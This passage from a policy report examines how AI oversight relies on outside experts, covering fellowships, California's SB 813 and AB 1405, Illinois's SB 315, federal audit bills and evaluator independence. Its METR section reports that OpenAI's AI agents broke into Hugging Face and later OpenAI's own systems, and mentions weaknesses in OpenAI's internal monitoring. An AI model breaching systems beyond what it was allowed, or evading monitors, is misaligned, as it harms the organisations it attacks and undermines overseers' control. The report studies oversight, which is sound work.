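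The agency supervises the borrowed expert's work, and federal conflict-of-interest laws generally treat the expert as a government employee. A professor therefore normally cannot take part in a decision that affects their home university's finances. But the laws do not automatically cover the interests of a foundation that funds the professor's research, and they mostly do not cover a donor that wants a particular policy but has no financial stake in it.

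European governments have similar arrangements. The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", usually from national ministries. The ministries keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds an allowance. In Britain, Yarin Gal became the first research director of the taskforce that preceded the AI Security Institute while keeping his position at Oxford. People seconded to a British department work under its managers and must follow Civil Service rules on conduct and confidentiality. Secondment also avoids full open recruitment, which has delayed the institute's hiring.

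University researchers have good reason to accept secondments because they see models and security information that their colleagues cannot. The government gets the skills of people who might never take a permanent job there. But researchers may be unable to publish what they learn, and two years without papers can damage a young academic's career. To attract more than a few established professors, governments could agree in advance which results researchers may publish.

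Fellowships add a third party, a nonprofit that selects experts, trains them and pays them to work in a government office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress in this way since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places experts in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The host office decides which fellows to accept and supervises them. Fellows may draft bills, prepare questions for hearings, brief politicians or meet lobbyists.

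Congress has its own ethics rules for people who work there on outside money. A House office may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor financially. Senate supervisors must report the source of pay for anyone who works for them on outside money for more than four weeks, and long-term fellows must agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct. These rules can stop a fellow from arranging a contract for the sponsor, but they do little about a fellow who sincerely shares the donor's views and got the job partly for that reason.

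### The 2023 dispute over philanthropic money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies, mainly through Horizon. Open Philanthropy was a large grant-maker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some fellows worked for senators or committees preparing AI legislation.

Critics accused the network of drawing attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, to distant catastrophes. They also feared that licensing rules for advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors, and pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on AI policy and that the host offices decided what the fellows worked on. Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows' work.

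The reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked, but not that any fellow had changed a bill in a way the senator opposed. That would be difficult to prove even if it happened, because staff members exert much of their influence by deciding which experts to call and which options to put in a memo. Horizon's defence is also incomplete, because a programme that selects applicants for their knowledge of AI risk will attract people who worry about it, even if the interviewers never ask about their opinions.

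In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also supported a special group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate. AAAS said the companies had no role in selecting or placing the fellows. The companies had a more direct interest than Moskovitz because the bills could have imposed costs on them, but this report drew less attention.

The same month, the dispute expanded to include RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that often works for the US government. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Politico reported that RAND staff had helped shape such provisions and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White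 House.

RAND acknowledged contributing, but said it had given officials analysis and donors did not determine its findings. Both accounts can be true. Officials had good reason to consult RAND, which had more technical staff working on the subject than most government departments, and Matheny would have had their attention without the grants. But the grants allowed RAND to have detailed proposals ready when the White House was in a hurry, and a donor can influence policy in this way without asking for anything.

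In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its new AI safety institute's plans to fund outside research. They complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose the recipients, and that some AI safety research lacked proper scientific review. NIST answered that it was considering a competitive process. The committee's complaint was more useful than the argument over donors' motives, because open competition would help prevent favouritism towards any contractor, whatever its views.

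President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, undoing RAND's most visible success of 2023. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some critics have since focused on the links between AI evaluators and effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy grew out of.

If a member of the EU's scientific panel had received a relevant grant from Open Philanthropy in the past five years, they would have to declare it, and the Commission would publish the declaration. The US Senate's form identifies whoever pays the fellow. This may be an intermediary such as Horizon, so a reader may have to look elsewhere for the original donor.

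## Private verifiers approved by the state or hired by companies

Under a law California passed in September 2026, the state will approve private organisations to assess AI systems, and AI companies may then hire and pay one of them. This arrangement outsources more of the technical work than any other. The state decides which organisations are competent and can withdraw its approval, but its officials may never see the model, the tests or the results.

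### The idea of a regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in a 2023 paper. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves have no democratic mandate. In their design, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome and requires every AI company to hire one. The private regulators write the detailed rules and check the companies. The government oversees the regulators and revokes the licences of any that miss the outcome.

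Hadfield and Clark expect competition to help because a private regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way to reach the outcome will win clients. Private regulators can also pay engineers market salaries and serve companies in several countries, which government agencies can rarely do.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in April 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could opt in to supervision by a licensed private body. Developers that met the body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if the government revoked the body's licence for negligence, which would give them a reason to avoid lax bodies.

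Private verifiers may compete for clients by being lenient. Suppose a verifier has ten clients that each pay $2 million a year. If it fails one of them, that client moves to a rival and the verifier loses $2 million a year. If it wrongly passes the client, it keeps the fee but risks losing its licence and all $20 million in annual fees. Leniency is then profitable if the state has less than a 10% chance of finding out.

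Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on government oversight to prevent it. That could work for self-driving cars, because the state can count accidents. Oversight is much harder when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened. The state would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to outsource.

Reputation may also keep verifiers honest. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them, and the fraud came to light only in 2001, when Enron reported heavy losses and had to correct its accounts. Financial losses may not expose an AI auditor's mistake, because a model with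 a dangerous ability that the auditor missed can keep making money for years.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 originally covered how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, as the earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By the end of March 2025, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the text with a plan much like Ball's. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional.

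The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) uses an example to show how broadly the bill limited lawsuits. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars onto public streets anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee's analysts feared that certified developers would do only what the certificate required, and that certifiers competing for business would start a "race to the bottom".

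The attorney general would have had little control over the certifiers. The office would have had to designate at least one and could not have changed an applicant's plan. Each certifier would also have audited its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. The bill would therefore have created a market for Fathom's own services, with few competitors.

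Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the shield. Trade associations also opposed the bill, partly because it kept industry out of the certifying bodies. A group of academics and civil society experts supported it, arguing that traditional agencies cannot keep up with AI.

| Version | Who approves verifiers | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
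| Amendments agreed at the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the injured person can present evidence against this |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No provision |
| Amendments agreed for the July 2026 hearing | A commission that also sets safety standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Final text, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

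The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0 after McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) examined the version of 5 January 2026, which no longer included the presumption and introduced the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for the private verifiers.

The final wording keeps little of the original legal protection. A court may take an audit into account, but the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original defence, had said courts could already do that. The wording refers to the "fact that an audit has been performed", not to what the auditor found. A developer could try to impress a jury by showing only that an audit took place, and the injured person's lawyers would then have to demand the report.

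The final law also dropped the seven-member commission that was still in the bill in the summer of 2026. The commission would have published minimum standards, along with "advanced" ones for companies that wanted to show they did more than the law required. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The law instead gives the work to an existing agency and requires no advanced standards.

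Removing the liability shield was right, because the shield would have left injured people to bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. But removing it also took away the main reason for a company to seek certification. California's final law neither requires companies to buy verification, as Hadfield and Clark propose, nor rewards them for it, as Ball proposes.

### What California's two laws require

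The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Universities, nonprofits, companies, partnerships and individuals can apply if they audit AI for others. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ people with enough technical skill, manage conflicts of interest and work independently of the company they assess. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but its fee must not depend on the result.

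The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The possible grounds are failure to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, security lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The 2025 bill also let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified system caused significant harm. The final law does not list such harm as a ground, so the agency would have to connect the harm to something the IVO did wrong.

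Working groups will help the agency choose standards and criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer groups and trade unions "as appropriate", but does not have to give them seats. AI companies will therefore help decide who is fit to check them. Their engineers know which tests work, and the presence of rivals makes it harder for one company to tailor the criteria to itself, though it does less to prevent criteria that suit all of them.

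Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance or funding. The law does not require the IVO to report what it found at any company. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the agency designates its first IVO in January 2028, legislators may have to wait until 2029 to read about its methods.

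SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework. The phrase "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is therefore inaccurate. Companies might still hire an IVO to reassure business customers, insurers or the officials who buy software for the state. A real market would develop only if those groups insisted on an IVO's assessment, and it is too early to know whether they will.

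Governor Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, 9 September. From January 2029, it bans unregistered people and firms from selling or carrying out audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must give the client a signed report and must not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. The public can report misconduct through the register's website. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

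Legislators loosened the bill's rules on auditor independence. The 2025 version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bans them from seeking a job with a client during the audit, and from auditing a company if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably impair their judgment. This general rule can cover conflicts that the 12-month bans would have missed, such as a large consultancy contract, but officials will have to argue over each case.

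Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because the state's Board of Accountancy already supervises them. This makes it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market. These firms have long worked under professional discipline, but they lack similar experience in testing whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed.

The Government Operations Agency estimated that even a register of auditors, as proposed in July 2025, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors had to cover the lower sum through fees, each would pay $100,000 a year. Many nonprofits could not afford that, though an accounting firm could. California could charge small auditors less or pay part of the cost from taxes.

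### Compulsory audits in Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, assess the company's internal controls, and explain any significant departure from the law. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the company must publish a summary.

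Under Illinois's SB 315, the company selects its auditor. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but trade associations told California's legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. These associations represent companies that would face the audits, so they had an interest in delay, but they were right about the standards. Illinois has required companies to hire auditors before anyone has decided who is qualified. California will approve auditors without requiring companies to hire them, and Illinois could eventually use California's list.

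The audit also largely checks whether a company follows its own plans. SB 315 requires each developer to write a safety framework and follow it. As with the EU's code of practice, a company that sets lenient limits could do as well in the audit as one that sets strict limits.

California's legislators have tried several times to make audits compulsory. They removed audit requirements from SB 53, the law on advanced models, and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, before passing both laws. They also dropped audits from another chatbot bill, which Newsom then vetoed. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license IVOs, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Legislators have also proposed an IVO scheme in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

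In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than any of the state laws. The federal AI testing centre would license IVOs and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. The IVO would check whether the company obeyed the law and whether its safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the audits in Illinois. The centre would receive the results and could refer a company to the attorney general. It could also suspend an IVO that broke the rules.

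The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill that its sponsors drew from the earlier draft, followed on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It includes independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. Illinois's audits could end if Congress overrides the state law and the federal replacement starts late.

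Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. That may be right, but Fathom also hoped to become a verifier in California. A more serious difficulty is that, under the June draft, the poorly funded federal testing centre would have to supervise the verifiers. If six developers each had two audits a year, the centre would receive 12 reports. A small team could read those, but repeating even a sample of the tests would take many more people.

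### The White House accord

Six companies have agreed to hire auditors, though no law requires it. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

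Each company chooses its own auditor and must hire one by the deadline, but there is no date for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. With four weeks left, the White House was still setting a deadline for hiring, so some of the six companies had probably not chosen an auditor. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will pick auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

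However, the accord is much faster than the state laws. Auditors could start work in January 2027, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before its register opens. They may also learn lessons about auditing AI companies that the states can use.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is a good one. Under the accord, nobody with legal power seems to be responsible for auditing them.

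Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which suggests conditions for companies to accept. It followed calls from the heads of several AI companies for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, much as METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had recently done in an investigation at OpenAI. Under these conditions, an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. The evaluators should control what they write and be open about their methods and access. Each company should also take in several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. This would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient verifier, because a lenient report would appear alongside the others.

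| Scheme | Who selects the verifier | Who pays | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, at market rates | The company; the state gets reports on the IVO's methods and funding | No automatic penalty; a court may consider the audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | The company | Two state authorities; the public gets a summary | The auditor reports the departures from the law, and the attorney general can read them |
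| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | The company, from federally licensed IVOs | The company | The federal centre, which publishes overall findings | The centre can refer the company to the attorney general |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Unclear | No legal penalty |

In every row of the table, the company selects and pays the verifier. In a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, Anthropic proposed paying evaluators through government grants or a pooled fund, so that they would not depend on any one developer. A levy on all large developers could finance the fund, and a regulator could assign the evaluators. Verifiers would then have no reason to please a particular client, but they would also have less reason to find cheaper methods, which was the point of having a market. That trade-off seems worthwhile for catastrophic risks,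 where the state can hardly tell a lenient verifier from an efficient one.

### How deep an audit goes

A January 2026 proposal defines "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep and secure access to information the company does not publish. The proposal introduced four AI Assurance Levels because audits with the same name can differ greatly in what they prove.

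Auditors at the lowest level, AAL-1, examine particular systems for a limited time and have to trust much of what the company tells them. At AAL-4, the highest level, they verify continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

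Suppose a company claims that it tests whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before its own staff may use the model. An auditor at the lowest level might read the test records for one model and interview the team, but a dishonest company could leave another model off the list. To rule this out, auditors would need continuing access to records of the company's computing power, so that they could notice a large undisclosed training run. Few companies would volunteer for this kind of monitoring, which is closer to arms control than to accounting.

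Assurance levels would help a regulator most by providing shared terms for how thorough an audit was. Illinois requires that auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which a company and its auditor could interpret broadly or narrowly. If the audit report also had to state an assurance level, officials could at least tell whether the auditor did a two-week review or had a permanent presence at the company.

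The proposal is for mainly private auditors under public oversight. Its rationale is that publishing more information is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. That is a strong argument for having outside experts examine those details, but they could be government testers. The case for using private auditors instead depends on governments having too few staff, paying too little and moving too slowly. It is therefore stronger in the United States, where the federal centre is tiny, than in Britain, which already has a large testing team.

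Access to a company's operations is not enough for an outside evaluator to reach a finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and appeared when leading companies had promised such access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, to predict how people will use an AI system, or even to agree on the main risks. An auditor with full access to a company's documents would still face these difficulties.

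*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a poorly designed scheme could overlook the most important ways in which AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. A sound scheme must therefore start from the harm and work back to what the auditor examines. The first version of SB 813 clearly protected companies more than the public. Illinois's law avoids this problem because an audit gives the company no immunity, but the law concentrates on catastrophic risks and so does little about discrimination.

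A narrow scope can defeat even a compulsory audit, as New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows. The 2021 law requires employers to have certain tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. The law covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer that considers its software merely advisory need not publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

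## How outside experts become dependent on those they assess

METR, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2026, takes no fees from AI companies, so it avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. But it still needs companies' permission to study their unreleased models. An outside expert group can depend on companies for model access and computing, on donors for money, on governments for contracts, and on a small pool of people who have worked together and often think alike. Each dependence can lead to capture, in which a regulator or its advisers come to favour the interests or share the outlook of a company or another narrow group.

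| Dependence | What it could distort | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| On companies, for access and computing | The questions a group asks and how it words a damaging finding | Compare drafts with published reports, and compare results with those of testers whose access the company cannot withdraw |
| On donors, for money | Which dangers a group studies | Compare its topics before and after a large grant, and with those of groups that have other donors |
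| On governments, for contracts | Criticism of the customer's own rules and tests | Compare what contractors and other experts write in public consultations |
| On a small pool of people and ideas | Assumptions that everyone in the pool shares | Give the same task to specialists from another field and see where they disagree |

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites a Cochrane review, which found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. AI evaluators have published too few comparable reports for a similar comparison, and most of the drafts are confidential.

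The earlier evidence on AI comes mostly from interviews. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences regulation in the United States. The experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and "academic capture" in ten. Academic capture means that companies influence research, for instance by funding it. Companies' control of information came up in nine interviews, and the status of industry figures and influence over the media came up in seven each. These counts don't measure how much any of the channels changed policy.

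*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controlled the resources for 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Groups that designed a test but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the study's definitions, which count evaluators as fully independent only if they can criticise a model without risking their access. The study's distinction between grants and company credits is still useful. It treats a grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the funding lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

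### What a damaging finding costs

An evaluator that publishes a damaging finding may lose access to the company's next model. Its expected loss is p × V, where p is the chance of losing access because of the finding and V is the value of future access. If publishing brings a benefit B, in reputation and progress towards its mission, the evaluator is better off publishing only when B is greater than p × V.

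Suppose an evaluator values future access to a company's AI systems at $5 million (an invented figure). It has found a serious flaw and can describe it bluntly or mildly. The blunt report would do more good but annoy the company more.

| | Blunt report | Mild report |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of publishing (B) | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance of losing access if the company decides | 20% | 5% |
| Expected cost (p × V) | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
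| Net result | –$400,000 | +$150,000 |
| Chance of losing access under a legal right | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost (p × V) | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Net result | +$500,000 | +$375,000 |

When the company controls access, an evaluator serves its own interests best by publishing a mild report. The report discloses the flaw and contains nothing false, so an outsider checking it for errors will find none. If the evaluator has a legal right of access, a blunt report becomes the better choice, though it still carries a small risk because the company can respond slowly or argue about confidentiality.

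Hiring people of good character does not solve the problem, because an evaluator with no selfish motive faces the same calculation. If a harsh report leads companies to stop inviting outsiders, the public loses information about future models, and a conscientious evaluator will include that loss in V.

In the EU, the European Commission holds the legal right of access. It can fine a company that refuses access to Commission-appointed experts. The experts then depend less on the company and more on the Commission, which decides whether to appoint them again. That is an improvement, since the Commission has less to lose than the company from a damaging finding. But it could still prefer not to appoint experts who embarrass it, for instance by criticising the Code of Practice.

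Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports calls for "safe harbors", legal protection for outside evaluators. These would help most with models that are already public, where researchers fear lawsuits or blocked accounts, but would not by themselves give anyone access to a company's unreleased models.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

No regulator commissioned the outside investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR published its ideas for such investigations on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, four days before the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the agreement in unusual detail.

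Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled ones METR had already proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out related behaviour during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. A regulator would probably have wanted to know about all three.

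Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. After METR raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited the team back twice and increased the number of detailed records from about 285 to about 1,300. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

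METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, put this sum in the headline. The credits equal about 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August it had raised in six months, so METR could have paid for them and avoided an easy criticism. But it could not have bought the confidential records anywhere else. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

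How the team used the credits matters more than their price. It could not read all the records itself, so it relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Stan wrote that this model came from the same family as one involved in the attack, but METR reported that about 5% of the agents involved were running on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. A second model from another company would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share its records outside the company.

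OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it stated that OpenAI had not, except where marked in the text. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

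METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It says it was "consciously aware" that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. It stands by its conclusions. This is an example of p × V, and METR deserves credit for admitting it, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. A regulator could find out by comparing the private report with the published one, and the AI Office could probably ask OpenAI for the private report under its power to demand documents.

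METR's later work suggests that p was low in this case. On 22 October it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which an employee had spent three weeks testing with a colleague from Redwood. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI clearly did not cut METR off for publishing unwelcome findings. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have reacted if METR had not softened its report, or if the press had paid less attention to it.

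In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its first tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. It now has written terms, but a company can still decline to sign the next agreement.

### Personal ties and the small field

Soon after METR published the report, a family connection drew attention. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who announced on 9 September, two weeks after publication, that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). That is relevant, but it does not cover any talks about the seat before the appointment. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry,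 including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, so he hardly joined to defend the company. Readers of the report would still want to know about the connection.

Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people see advanced AI as a grave danger. Closeness to companies should make an evaluator too lenient, whereas a strong belief in AI catastrophe should make it too alarmed, so a critic who raises both objections needs to explain which findings are wrong and in which direction.

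The White House also weakens its objection by preferring that the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, but a company judging its own model is less independent than an evaluator who has friends on the company's staff.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes a comparison made by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between evaluators working inside AI companies and the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

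Gyges is right that METR cannot do a bank supervisor's job, because METR has only a contract and lacks a supervisor's state power. An outsider who can look at the evidence and publish most of what it shows is still much better than no check at all, though weaker than a regulator.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, which explains the ties, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. Somebody who has trained a large model knows where to look for its weaknesses, and a regulator that excluded everyone with a friend at OpenAI might be left with nobody competent. The ties still carry risks, and the shortage of experts is a reason to manage conflicts of interest more carefully, because the regulator cannot simply choose someone else.

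### What donors can influence

METR refuses company money, which makes it more dependent on donors. It does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations they direct. METR says its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick Takes* that evaluators need a lot of money because they compete with AI companies for the same staff.

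METR has many donors, so it could probably survive the loss of one. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and tests models, relies more heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025 and several smaller sums. A donor that large can decide whether a programme exists, so it has more influence over which questions a group studies than over the answers.

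The researcher Bak-Coleman mapped the personal and financial links among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and found the same people on several boards and staffs. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. The map does not show that any of these links changed a finding. His argument about public trust is more convincing. The standard in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. A donor's shares in the company being tested could well fail that standard, even if the donor never contacts the evaluator.

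### Contractors who also write rules or test for companies

Dependence on governments is harder to see because the regulator chooses the contractors and has little reason to complain if they are agreeable. A group that hopes for a second contract may hesitate to call the regulator's rules useless or its test programme a waste. The group may also have an interest in more regulation. Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, told Curi that companies' transparency depends on goodwill and that this is not enough. Many experts without contracts agree, but SaferAI works for both the AI Office and the British institute, and stricter rules would probably bring it more work.

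The same groups also fill several roles. Technopolis Group and GovAI, at least, worked on both the EU Code and the testing contracts, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the Code's drafting. Other groups may have done both, since several of the six testing lots have no well-publicised list of contractors.

| Group | Work for public bodies | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Technopolis Group | Leads the EU contract on sociotechnical risks | Helped prepare the Code |
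| GovAI | Subcontractor for the EU weapons tests | One of its staff helped draft the Code and sits on the EU scientific panel |
| FAR.AI | Leads the EU weapons tests; red teaming for the tests on manipulation | A co-founder sits on the EU scientific panel |
| SecureBio | EU weapons tests; an earlier American contract | Assesses companies' models before release |
| METR | EU contract on loss of control; funding from the British institute | Assesses models and safety reports of OpenAI and Anthropic |

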